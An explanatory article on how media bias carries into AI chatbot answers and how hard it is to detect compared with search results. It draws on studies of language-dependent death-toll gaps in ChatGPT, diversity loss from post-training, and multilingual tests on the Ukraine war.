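# Media bias in AI chatbot answers, and how hard it is to check compared with search results

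## What media bias is, and how chatbots and search engines answer a question

Media bias is a systematic slant in the events that news outlets cover, the facts and voices they include, or the words they use. AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which answer questions in ordinary prose, were trained on huge amounts of online text, including news. Many of them also search the web before they answer. A slant in the news can therefore reappear in a chatbot's answer, often without the name of the outlet it came from. Search engines also pass on slanted news, but as links to outlets that readers can see and may already have an opinion about.

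### One question, two routes

Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked the model behind ChatGPT how many people the Israeli airstrike on the Nuseirat refugee camp in Gaza killed on 21 August 2014, along with questions about 99 other airstrikes. The Nuseirat question is a useful example because the answer is a single number, yet few people could say offhand whether a given number is right.

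A classical search engine, meaning one that returns a ranked list of links and leaves the reading to the user, does most of its work before anyone types the question. Its crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, has already downloaded copies of billions of pages. From these the engine builds an index, much like the one at the back of a book, which records the pages on which each word occurs. When the question arrives, the engine looks up "airstrike", "Nuseirat" and the date, collects the pages that match, and ranks them by a formula that weighs such things as how well the words fit, how many other sites link to the page and how recent it is. (Modern engines match meanings as well as words, but the outline holds.)

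The user then sees ten or so links, each with a headline, the outlet's name and a line or two of text. The links might lead to a news agency's report from that day, an Israeli newspaper, a Palestinian news site and a rights group's later count. To get an answer, the user has to open a few pages, notice that one gives the deaths from this strike and another the deaths from the whole day, and decide what to believe. The ranking has some influence on that decision because it determines which outlets the user sees first.

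A chatbot instead generates its answer with a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, the model learns from web pages, news, books and posts to predict the next piece of text from the pieces before it. According to Steinert and Kazenwadel, ChatGPT's training text includes books, Wikipedia and a copy of the openly accessible web. They say that more than half of the text is in English and that some of it comes from unvetted social media posts.

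Pretraining leaves the model with a very large set of numbers that make some continuations of a sentence more probable than others, not with stored copies of those pages. Steinert and Kazenwadel expect the model to give the modal answer, the account that appears most often in the relevant training text. They also expect the prompt language, the language in which the user asks, to largely determine which text is relevant. When the model gives a death toll for Nuseirat, the number is usually no longer connected to any particular report.

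Next, in post-training, developers train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. This shapes its tone, how it handles politics and how readily it commits to an answer, so it can substantially change the response to a question like the one about Nuseirat. GPT-4 gave precise death tolls less often than the older GPT-3.5 did, and Steinert and Kazenwadel suggest that OpenAI may have trained the newer model to be more cautious on topics with little training text.

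Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they search the web, read some of the pages they find, and use those pages to write an answer, often with links. Retrieval is most useful for events that the training text barely covers, such as a single airstrike from 2014. The user still gets one written answer, and does not see how the chatbot chose the pages, the wording, or which of several conflicting numbers to report. If the user asks again, the number may change, because chatbots usually pick each piece of text with a little randomness.

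### Who uses chatbots for news

Search engines and chatbots have begun to merge. Google now places an AI-written summary, the AI Overview, above the links for many searches, and it offers a conversational version of search called AI Mode. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, describes AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional Search as becoming one product. The term "classical search engine" therefore increasingly refers to a way of working more than a product people can use.

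Google switches AI Overviews off for some news queries, particularly those about breaking stories, and shows a row of original reports instead, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Searches for the background to a story can still bring up an AI Overview. A question about an airstrike twelve years ago would presumably count as a background search.

The most widely cited figure for news use comes from the same chapter of the yearly report by the Reuters Institute (2026), a research centre for journalism at the University of Oxford. In a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, 10% had used an AI chatbot for news in the previous week, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% named AI as their main source of news. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and it was higher among people who follow the news closely and among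 those on the far left and far right. Much of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe, while the trade publication Press Gazette pointed out that the figure is not rising in the UK and the US.

Ten per cent is small compared with the number of people who use these products for any purpose. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026), though it calls this figure "collective" and may be including products other than ChatGPT. Alphabet counted more than a billion monthly users of Google's chatbot (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). The two totals are not directly comparable because one is weekly and the other is monthly.

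The 10% probably also understates how many people encounter news through AI, because somebody who asks AI about Nuseirat in 2026 may not think of it as getting news. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a separate survey in which 9% of people in six countries used AI for news, compared with 3% in 2024. In the same survey, 24% used it to research a topic and 18% to answer factual questions. 57% of respondents had seen or used an AI-generated answer in a search engine in the previous week, whether or not they had looked for one.

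When asked why they use AI, 64% of Simon's respondents chose speed and ease, while only 21% said that the information was more reliable than what they got elsewhere. Still, 75% of people who relied on AI for factual questions trusted the answers.

### Three kinds of media bias

The most basic kind of media bias is in which events the news covers. Killings in the countryside reach the news less often than killings in cities, partly because of blocked roads, destroyed bridges, damaged power grids, and danger to reporters, according to Steinert and Kazenwadel. Even researchers have trouble avoiding this gap. Steinert and Kazenwadel took their airstrikes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's event dataset, a standard record of organised violence that relies on international news reports, so their sample could not include an airstrike that no international outlet covered.

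News can also cover an event but leave out some of the facts or people involved. Steinert and Kazenwadel searched the news database LexisNexis for Turkish reports on 50 Turkish airstrikes against Kurdish targets, published on the day of each strike or in the three days after. For 49 of the strikes, they found no Turkish report with a death toll. For the other, they found a reported toll of one, while the Uppsala dataset records five deaths. Searching one database over four days will miss some articles, so the true gap may be smaller. Some of the strikes may also have gone unreported, so the 49 may include events that got no coverage as well as events covered without a death toll.

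Bias can also appear in wording. One newspaper may write that the army killed three "terrorists", while another calls the same men "guerrillas". Such word choices can reappear in chatbot answers. Steinert and Kazenwadel found that "terrorist" was more than six times as frequent in Hebrew as in Arabic in the answers they collected about Israeli airstrikes. In those about Turkish airstrikes, "innocent" appeared only in Kurdish.

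A news report can be biased without containing a false statement. Suppose an airstrike kills the commander of an armed group and four members of the family next door. One newspaper reports that the air force killed a commander. Another reports that an airstrike killed four members of a family in their home. Both reports are true, and a fact-checker would pass them both. The slant is in what each one omits, and someone who reads only one report cannot detect the omission from its text alone.

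A single article like that proves little, since space is short and reporters miss things. The omission becomes media bias when the same newspaper reports the commanders and leaves out the families in strike after strike, even if nobody intends it. Steinert and Kazenwadel discuss the reasons governments and armed groups have to play down the deaths they cause and play up the deaths they suffer. They add that independent reporters also undercount violence in wartime because it is so hard to verify.

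### The claim, and what "checking" can mean

Steinert and Kazenwadel write that language models give "an appearance of objectivity", since the answer sounds even and informed regardless of what it is based on. They add that a critical citizen may be able to tell a good newspaper from a poor one, but is less likely to understand where a model's slant comes from, so ChatGPT makes media bias especially hard to identify. The University of Zurich's press release on the study, *User Language Distorts ChatGPT Information on Armed Conflicts*, says that traditional media may also distort the news, but that most users will find the language-related biases of these models difficult to detect.

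GPT-3.5 also sometimes seems to have attached the death toll of one attack to another, which they regard as a source of bias that classical search engines don't have. This seems right, although a search engine can put the wrong page first. On that page, the number still appears next to its date and place, so a careful reader can spot the mismatch.

The evidence covers only part of the claim. Steinert and Kazenwadel measured the chatbot's answers and found that death tolls were about a third lower, on average, in the language of the side that had carried out the airstrike. They did not test whether readers noticed a slant, either in those answers or in a page of search results. The part about what citizens can detect is a plausible inference from how the technology works. It also dates from models that answered from their training text, before links to web pages became a common part of a chatbot's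 answer. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, found that answers about the war in Ukraine still vary with the prompt language in much newer models, and shares the worry that users may take an answer for an independent assessment. Chupilkin did not test readers either, and says that studies with human users are needed to find out whether such answers change anyone's beliefs.

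Checking an answer can mean recognising the source, comparing sources, or testing for a pattern over many questions. Whether the claim holds depends a good deal on which kind of checking it refers to.

When Steinert and Kazenwadel write about good and poor newspapers, they have in mind a reader who recognises the source of a statement and applies what they know about that outlet. This takes provenance, the record of which source a statement came from. On a results page for Nuseirat, the outlet's name appears beside each headline, so a reader who recognises a site run by one of the warring parties can discount its numbers. An unfamiliar name helps much less. A chatbot that answers from its training text has no record of the source. If the user asks for one, the model generates it the same way it generated the answer, and the article it names may not exist. Retrieval restores some provenance,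 as long as the linked page actually contains the number.

Some people ask the chatbot itself to do this checking. In the Reuters Institute survey, 33% of those who use chatbots for news had asked one to assess how reliable a news source is. This use ranks high in Turkey and Hong Kong, where press freedom is low and people have good reason to check. But the chatbot may be biased too, so the user still has to check its assessment for bias.

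Comparing sources means setting two or more accounts of the same event side by side. Even a reader who knows nothing about the outlets can see when they disagree over the death toll. A results page links to several accounts, though a reader may open only one. A chatbot combines the accounts into one answer, which may leave out the disagreement. If a user asks how Israeli and Palestinian outlets each reported the strike, however, a chatbot with retrieval may show more of the disagreement than most people would have found themselves. In the same survey, 35% of users said one reason they use chatbots is to compile stories from different outlets. But users have to suspect a disagreement before they think to ask for such a comparison.

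Of the three, only testing for a pattern over many questions deals with bias as a systematic slant. Researchers call this an audit, and a single user can attempt a small one by asking the same question several times in different words or languages. One answer about Nuseirat, however well sourced, cannot show whether a chatbot tends to give lower numbers in Hebrew than in Arabic, and one search cannot show such a pattern in a search engine either.

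Chatbots may even be easier to check in this way. A script can put the same question to a model thousands of times, changing only the language. Chupilkin collected 67,200 scores in 112 languages. News archives are harder to work with. To compare the chatbot's answers with press coverage, Steinert and Kazenwadel had to search for the articles, sort them and read off the death tolls by hand. LexisNexis held no Hebrew or Kurdish news, so they could test the chatbot in all four languages of their study but the newspapers in only two.

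## How a model comes to repeat the most common account

Pretraining alone produces a language model that reflects all the accounts in its training text roughly in proportion to how common they are. The model doesn't automatically give the most common account, the modal answer, even though that text is the easiest to predict. Much of the tilt towards it comes later, from the way a chatbot picks its words and from post-training.

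### From a hundred reports to one answer

Suppose the training text contains a hundred reports of the same airstrike. Sixty give the death toll as five, thirty give it as nine, and ten describe a hit on an empty building. In pretraining, the model processes each report up to the point where the toll appears and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that followed. A probability of 60% gives a penalty of 0.51, 10% gives 2.30, and 1% gives 4.61. After each penalty, the training program adjusts the model slightly to reduce the penalty for the same text next time.

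Over the hundred reports, the model gets the lowest average penalty when its probabilities match each account's share of the reports, whichever account is true. If it gives 60% to five deaths, 30% to nine and 10% to the empty building, its average penalty is 0.90. Treating the three accounts as equally likely raises the average to 1.10. Putting 98% on five deaths and 1% on each of the others raises it to 1.85, because each of the forty reports that give another account adds a large penalty.

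In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When all the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the models gave the two versions about equal probability, in line with their equal shares of the training data. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the models gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs, and when it supplied 80%, they did so in 90% of pairs. When the wrong solutions were as common as the correct ones but followed no pattern, a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave the correct solution 59% of the probability.

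If news text works the same way, a model should be more likely to learn a wrong death toll that every outlet copies from one press release than scattered errors by individual reporters. This is an extrapolation, since Krestnikov's models were far smaller than commercial ones and he makes no claims about the latter. In one version of his experiment, a consistent false rule also did slightly worse than the true one.

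The chatbot still has to turn probabilities into an answer. If it drew each continuation in proportion to its probability, six users in ten would read that five people died. Developers can change the draw with a setting called temperature, written T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures make them more even. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) describes this as a common way to make a model's output more varied. Lower temperatures make the most likely continuation even more likely, and at 0 the program always chooses it.

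With T = 0.6, the power is about 1.67. Raising the three shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to that power gives 0.427, 0.134 and 0.022, and dividing each of these by their sum gives about 73%, 23% and 4%.

| How the chatbot picks | Five deaths | Nine deaths | Empty building | Effective number of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the text (T = 1) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.45 |
| T = 0.6 | 73% | 23% | 4% | 1.99 |
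| Always the likeliest (T = 0) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The last column measures how much variety is left. It is the exponential of the shares' entropy, which is the sum of each share times its own logarithm, with the sign changed. Three equally common accounts would score exactly 3. The 60/30/10 split scores 2.45, because the third account is too rare to add much, and a temperature of 0.6 lowers the score to about 1.99. At that temperature, the empty building appears in one answer out of 27, although one report in ten described it.

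This is a simplification, because models sample words (or parts of words), not whole accounts. Suppose the sixty reports of five deaths begin with three different words, twenty reports each, while the thirty reports of nine deaths all begin with a fourth. A program that always picks the likeliest next word will start with that word, which leads toward nine deaths, even though five is the more common account. Uniform wording, as well as the number of reports, can therefore make a model more likely to repeat an account. The wording of the question also matters, because it makes some reports more relevant than others.

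### What post-training narrows

A low temperature reduces the variety of a model's answers, but a developer can turn it back up. Post-training also reduces variety, and that loss is harder to undo because post-training changes the model's probabilities themselves.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces this loss in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt, at a temperature of 0.6, on 15 kinds of task. The 16 answers amounted to about 3.4 effectively different ones after pretraining and about 1.8 after post-training. The temperature was the same for both, so the extra narrowing came from the training.

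How quickly Olmo lost variety depended on the examples it learned from. One version learned from answers written by just two other models and lost 62% of its variety in meaning at that stage. Another version, with a broader mix of examples, lost 38% at that stage, and most of its further loss came later, when the developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Both ended up with little more than a third of their original variety. The first version lost the most on questions about contested values and questions that invite a popular misconception, almost 80% in each case.

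The wording stayed as varied as before or became more varied. This seems important for anyone who checks a chatbot by asking again, because answers in different words can look like different opinions even when they express the same one.

Some of this narrowing is welcome, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different answers. In one set of programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues attributed more than 90% of the lost variety to the removal of wrong answers. In maths, however, more than half of the loss was in the variety of correct answers. On the misconception questions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers gave worse results than taking a single answer, because the models had converged on the misconception. A user who asks several times and goes with the majority would have the same problem.

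*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared models with half a billion to 72 billion parameters, before and after post-training, by having them write stories that begin "Once upon a time". Larger models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones before post-training, but generally less varied ones afterwards. The researchers suggest that a larger model fits the post-training examples more closely, and those examples cover a much narrower range than the web does. Consistent with this, adding more post-training examples reduced variety further.

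A similar loss of variety appears in answers about public policy, which are closer to news than stories are. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked models from eight families 64 versions of a question about the best response to climate change, 50 times each, and recorded which solutions the answers mentioned. The odds of an answer mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times higher in the large post-trained models than in the smaller models that had only been pretrained. Social and political approaches and alternative economic systems became rarer. In answers about poverty and homelessness, universal basic income and retraining for new jobs became more common after post-training, while reforms affecting landlords and pensions became rarer.

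If post-training can make a chatbot mention one solution far more often and another much less often, the account it repeats most may not be the most common one in its pretraining text. It may instead be the one that the developers' examples favoured. The result can also differ between models. After post-training, the eight families were less likely to mention nuclear power, but the newer commercial models in the same study mentioned it much more often.

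The answers that models leave out may also be good ones. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. They got Euclid's proof every time, although mathematicians know at least 200 others. When they asked a hundred times for a text about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. Asking for alternatives brought back some of the missing answers, but a substantial gap remained. Such a request also works best for people who already suspect that there are other answers.

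### Familiar pairings and rarely reported events

The airstrike example assumed that a hundred reports exist and that the model keeps them separate from reports of other events. Either assumption could be false for a minor airstrike, and older research shows the problems that result.

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, found that models often replace the correct answer with a word that appears more often with the subject. In their example, which uses invented numbers, "Canada" shares far more documents with "Toronto" than with "Ottawa", so a model that relies on these counts will name Toronto as the capital.

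GPT-J, an open model from 2021, wrongly gave Google as the owner of Bell Labs. In its training text, Bell Labs appeared with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia, the correct answer, in 1,744. It also gave Tokyo as the place where the film director Yutaka Abe died. His name appeared with Tokyo in 43 documents and with Kyoto, where he died, in 14. In 38% of GPT-J's failures, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the correct one did, and for the rarest pairings of subject and correct answer the figure was 95%. Larger models, including GPT-4, made fewer mistakes overall but still did worse on rare pairings, although Kang and Choi had to use GPT-J's training text in place of OpenAI's to estimate how rare each pairing was.

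Repeating the most common association usually gives the right answer, which may be why models keep doing it. Kang and Choi found that choosing whichever plausible answer appears most often with the subject got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J did. This shortcut is least reliable when an obscure fact resembles a well-known one. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing (2025)* describes a competition in which more frequent knowledge suppresses less frequent knowledge during generation. That would fit GPT-3.5's apparent habit of giving one attack's death toll for another, since a little-reported airstrike is described in mostly the same words as a famous one nearby.

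Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, studied how well models answer questions about things that few documents mention. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents covered the fact, and more than 55% when ten thousand did.

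The researchers also tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who were given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers then trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had lost many documents, which is good evidence that the documents themselves made the difference. The researchers also found that five large collections of training text, assembled by different teams, covered and neglected much the same facts. If that is still true, a second chatbot is a weaker check on the first than it appears, because both may have been trained on little text about the same event.

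Models have improved greatly since then, but frequency still matters. *Memory vs. Context? (2026)* reports tests in which the prompt contradicted what a model had learned, for example by giving London as the capital of Poland. Across 31 models, larger models tended to give the memorised answer despite the prompt, as did models asked about more frequently mentioned subjects, although model families differed a good deal.

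Sticking to Warsaw is the right response to that prompt, but the same tendency becomes a problem when the new text is a correction. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model a relevant Wikipedia paragraph helped most with rare facts. Together, the two findings suggest that retrieval may help less with a famous event whose first, mistaken account is repeated throughout the training text.

### How varied are the claims, compared with search?

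The research described so far shows that chatbots' answers are less varied than what the models learned, but not whether a search engine would give readers more variety. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with search by measuring epistemic diversity, the number of distinct claims about a subject in a set of answers, weighted by how often each occurs.

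The researchers tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families, released between late 2022 and August 2025. The 155 topics included general ones, such as democracy and nuclear weapons, and people and events from 12 countries, such as the Falklands War and the Tigray War. For each topic, they used 200 prompts that resembled real requests, such as asking for an essay. Every model answered each prompt twice, once from its training alone and once with paragraphs from the top 20 search results, which produced 1.7 million answers in total.

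A language model then split these answers into 70 million individual claims, and a second program grouped claims that meant the same thing. It put two claims together only if each implied the other, because comparing wording and topic barely distinguishes "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" from the same sentence with a "not" in it.

The score for each topic is the effective number from the airstrike example, which ecologists use to count species and call Hill-Shannon diversity:

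D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group i. A thousand equally common claims score 1,000, and the score is lower if a few of them dominate. A score twice as high means the claims are effectively twice as varied. Because larger samples turn up more rare claims, the researchers also cut the samples down until each covered its own range of claims about equally well.

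For the baseline, Wright and colleagues typed each topic into Google, took up to the first 40 pages and put the text through the same steps. Every model scored lower on diversity than these pages. GPT-5 came closest, averaging 2,621 against 3,110 for search, which was 18.7% higher. Wright and colleagues regard this difference as a minimum, since they searched only for the bare topic and often could not cut the search sample down as far as the others.

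More encouragingly, diversity rose from one generation to the next in every model family except Qwen, with the largest jumps in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This counts against the common prediction that chatbots will present a shrinking range of ideas. The gap may also have narrowed since the study, whose newest model was GPT-5.

Giving the models search results also raised their average score, from about 940 to about 1,600, which closed roughly 30% of the gap with search. The gains were larger for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for those from the other countries, and larger where the search results were more varied. The researchers searched from the US, which may have limited the selection of results for some countries.

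They also warn that retrieval could lose its advantage if AI-written text fills the web. Hodel and West tested a related danger by training small models on their own output for ten rounds. A single model did best at first but deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, the best results came from four models that had each started with a different part of the data and then shared their output. The models were tiny and were tested on how well they predicted Wikipedia text, so the results are little help in predicting how soon anything similar might happen to the web.

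Larger models did worse in Wright and colleagues' study. Small models scored about 219 points more than medium ones, and large models scored about 186 points less than medium ones. The researchers suspect that large models memorise more and therefore reuse the same sentences. In experiments by Springer and colleagues, however, large models were more varied than small ones until post-training, which suggests that post-training is the cause. Wright and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their data cannot show which explanation is right, but post-training looks like the better one.

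The gap in diversity between chatbots and search doesn't show that search is more accurate, since a page full of invented claims would raise the diversity score. The topics all had reasonably developed Wikipedia articles, so the study leaves out the obscure events on which models do worst. It also compares what large groups of people would see. Hardly anyone opens 40 search results or sends a chatbot 200 prompts about the Falklands War. Someone with five minutes might well get more distinct claims from a chatbot's answer than from the single page they would otherwise have read. The stronger worry is that a million chatbot users will have more in common, both in what they learn and in what they miss, than a million people who each read one or two of those 40 pages.

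### Whose most common account?

To find out whose knowledge the answers contained, Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims about local people and events in eight countries with the English Wikipedia and with Wikipedia in the local language. The answers reflected significantly more of the English version for five countries and significantly more of the local version for none. So somebody who asks in English about a Brazilian president will mostly get what English speakers have written about her.

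This bears on the idea that a chatbot mirrors the press of whatever language the user writes in. The Wikipedia comparison shows that local knowledge carries over poorly into English answers. The model may have learned from Portuguese text about Brazil, but much of that seems to be missing when it answers in English. The comparison doesn't directly test the idea, because all the prompts were in English. In its simplest form, the idea is that the model draws only on training text in the prompt's language, and that would also lead it to repeat English claims.

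There are reasons to expect knowledge to transfer better from English to other languages than the reverse. English makes up most of ChatGPT's training text, and for many events there may be little text in any other language. A model trained on only a handful of Kurdish reports about an event can hardly give an account based on those reports alone.

It seems more likely that the prompt language changes how much weight the model gives to text in each language. Suppose that English text about an event favours account A over account B by 70 to 30, while local text favours B by 80 to 20. If a question in the local language drew on local text alone, B would be the more likely answer. If it draws on both, A remains more likely until local text carries 40% of the weight. Until then, a user who asks in the local language is still more likely to get the account that dominates in English, written in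 fluent local prose. Once local text carries more weight than that, B becomes the more likely answer, though the English text still raises the chance of A.

ChatGPT's answers in Turkish may reflect such a mixture. The Turkish reports that Steinert and Kazenwadel searched almost never gave a death toll, so a toll that ChatGPT gives in Turkish probably comes from later reports or from text in other languages, if it comes from a report at all.

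## The same question asked in different languages

The number of people an airstrike killed doesn't depend on the language of the question. If a chatbot gives one death toll in Hebrew and another in Arabic, at least one is wrong, and the difference must come from the chatbot or its training text. Steinert and Kazenwadel based their experiment on this, expecting ChatGPT to report fewer deaths in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked.

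The study compared questions asked in Hebrew and Arabic about Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians, and in Turkish and Kurmanji, a widely spoken form of Kurdish, about Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish targets. The attacker's language has more speakers in the Turkish conflict (about 90 to 100 million for Turkish and 15 to 20 million for Kurmanji) but fewer in the Israeli one (about 9 million for Hebrew and 380 million for Arabic). If both conflicts show a gap in the same direction, it can't simply reflect which language has more text.

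### Ten thousand answers about a hundred airstrikes

Steinert and Kazenwadel picked 50 airstrikes at random for each conflict and wrote a short question about each, giving the attacker, date and place. One question was how many people died in the Turkish airstrike on Midyat on 8 August 2015. They also told GPT-3.5 to act as an expert in quantitative military history, because too many of its answers lacked an exact number when it was given a more ordinary instruction, such as to be a helpful assistant. Their results therefore apply better to users who press for a figure than to those who ask casually.

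GPT-3.5 translated the instruction and the questions. A new session then received them in only one language and answered each question 50 times, at a temperature of 0.6. With 100 airstrikes, two languages for each airstrike and 50 repetitions, this produced 10,000 answers. The model translated the answers back into English, the researchers recorded the death tolls by hand, and native speakers checked a sample.

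On average, the death toll given was 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. The standard errors are 11 and 12 percentage points, so both gaps are very probably real, but the true size of each could be from about 10% to more than 50%.

"34% lower" also has a slightly unusual meaning here. For each airstrike, call the average Arabic estimate a and the average Hebrew estimate h. The researchers divided the difference by the mean of the two estimates, and then averaged the results over the N airstrikes for which both languages gave a death toll:

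gap = (1/N) × Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ) / ((aᵢ + hᵢ) / 2)

Suppose the Arabic answers average 14 deaths and the Hebrew answers average 10. The gap is the difference, 4, divided by the mean, 12, which is 33%. Most people would divide by the Arabic figure instead and call the Hebrew one 29% lower. Similarly, a 34% gap for an airstrike means the Hebrew answers give about 71 deaths for every 100 in the Arabic answers.

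The formula keeps a few extreme cases from dominating the average. If the Arabic answer gave 100 deaths and the Hebrew answer 10, dividing the difference by the Hebrew figure would produce a gap of 900%, while this formula gives 164%. The maximum is 200%, which occurs when the answer in one language gives no deaths.

The averages leave out evasive answers, in which GPT-3.5 denied that the airstrike had happened or described a different event. Steinert and Kazenwadel counted 50 of these in Hebrew and 52 in Turkish, compared with seven in Arabic and none in Kurdish. They don't say how many answers these counts are out of. The total is unlikely to be the 2,500 answers collected in each language, because they report that counting evasive answers as zero deaths raises the gap to more than 50%, and 50 zeros among 2,500 answers would hardly change the average. The total is unclear, so the contrast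 between the languages is more reliable than the counts.

Some evasive answers were worse than a low death toll because they described deaths on Turkey's own side. When asked in Turkish how many people Turkey had killed in airstrikes on Kurdish targets, GPT-3.5 often replied that 13 Turkish soldiers had died in a cave. This seems to come from February 2021, when the PKK, the Kurdish armed group that Turkey was fighting, executed 13 Turkish captives.

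To compare wording, the researchers asked a more open question about what had happened in each airstrike. The Arabic answers mentioned children being killed six times as often as the Hebrew ones, female victims three times as often and civilian casualties more than twice as often. The Arabic answers referred to the United Nations 13 times, and the Hebrew answers never did. "Hamas" was the fourth most common word stem in Hebrew but was not among the top 15 in Arabic, and "terrorist" was far more frequent in Hebrew.

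The differences between languages were less symmetrical for the other conflict. Answers in Kurdish mentioned killed children ten times as often as answers in Turkish, but the Turkish answers used "terrorist" only 8% more often. Someone who checked the Turkish answers only for loaded labels would have found little bias, because the main difference was in which victims those answers left out.

Steinert and Kazenwadel repeated the death toll questions with GPT-4 for ten airstrikes from each conflict. GPT-4 again gave higher death tolls and fewer evasive answers in the language of the people under attack. They call this evidence tentative, which is fair given that it covers only 20 airstrikes.

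### Where the extra deaths came from

The obvious explanation is that Arabic newspapers report more deaths than Hebrew ones and that ChatGPT repeats the figures printed in each language. The researchers could check this for the Arabic newspapers. They searched LexisNexis for Arabic reports as they did for Turkish ones, excluded running totals that covered several attacks, and used details such as the victims' identities to confirm that each report was about the right airstrike.

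The death tolls in the Arabic news matched those in the Uppsala dataset, but GPT-3.5's Arabic answers gave significantly higher tolls for the same airstrikes, so the Arabic press was probably not the source of the inflated numbers. Steinert and Kazenwadel attribute them to the mismatching described earlier, in which the model gives the death toll of a deadlier, better-known attack. They add that the model may also have given running totals.

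Language still matters in this explanation, but less directly. Arabic text covers many attacks that killed large numbers of Palestinians, so a model that picks the wrong attack can easily give a high number. If Hebrew text covers fewer of these attacks, the same mistake will produce a lower number or none.

The researchers also write that GPT-3.5's numbers in both languages were higher than those in the Arabic news. If so, its lower Hebrew figures were, on average, closer to the reported death tolls than its Arabic ones. The 34% does not measure how much the Israeli press, or ChatGPT in Hebrew, understates Palestinian deaths.

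The researchers had no Hebrew news to search, so they couldn't see whether the Hebrew press had reported lower tolls. The match between the Arabic news and the Uppsala dataset also doesn't prove that either is right, since both depend on what reporters could find out and may share some reports.

The media contributed to the gap mostly by omission. Steinert and Kazenwadel suggest that the chatbot's answers in Turkish were evasive because the Turkish news lacked death tolls. This is the best support in their data for the claim that a chatbot makes media bias harder to identify. Somebody who searches the Turkish news for one of these airstrikes and finds no death toll knows that it is missing, while a user who gets a fluent answer about 13 soldiers in a cave may not notice that anything was left out.

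They also compared the tone of the Arabic answers with that of Arabic news articles for five airstrikes, using standard lists of positive and negative words. The answers were consistently more negative than the articles, perhaps because GPT-3.5 had learned from social media and blogs as well as from news. Five airstrikes are too few to give this result much weight.

### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

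Steinert and Kazenwadel say a language gap is most likely in conflicts like the two they studied, because the opposing sides speak different languages. They expected the divide to be less clear-cut in Russia's war in Ukraine. In September 2026, Chupilkin tested three recent models on that war: GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The test used 20 statements in ten matched pairs. In one pair, the pro-Russian statement is that NATO's expansion bears substantial responsibility for the outbreak of the full-scale war, and the pro-Ukrainian statement is that Russia's expansionist foreign policy does. Each model scored its agreement with every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, which produced the 67,200 scores. Chupilkin then subtracted the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from the average agreement with the pro-Russian ones. This balance runs from −100,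 for complete agreement with Ukraine's side and none with Russia's, to 100 for the reverse.

The balance was negative in every language, so the answers leaned towards Ukraine even in Russian. It was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin. The lean was weakest in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, at −27.3.

The balance of the answers in Russian is only three points from the average across countries (−47.9), and the answers in Mandarin leaned slightly less towards Ukraine than those in Russian did. Ukrainian stands out more. If the models only repeated the most common account in the language of the question, the Russian answers should have been near the far end of the scale, unless Russian text online is much more critical of the war than Russia's media are. It seems more likely that text in other languages, or post-training, makes the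 Russian answers more like the rest.

A lean towards Ukraine is not in itself evidence of bias. Chupilkin sorted the statements by which side's argument they express, not by whether they are true, and some are much better founded than others. One pro-Ukrainian statement, for example, appeals to the country's internationally recognised borders. So the experiment can show that answers differ between languages, but not which language gets the fairest answers.

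Chupilkin tested whether the differences follow world politics by giving each country the average balance of its official languages and comparing these averages with three other measures. The last column of the table shows the squared correlation, the share of the variation between countries that the two measures have in common.

| Measure | Countries | Correlation with a more Russia-leaning balance | Shared variation |
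|---|---|---|---|
| Public favourability towards Russia | 35 | 0.57 | 32% |
| Not supporting Ukraine in six UN votes | 183 | 0.38 | 15% |
| Aid to Ukraine as a share of GDP | 41 | −0.71 | 50% |

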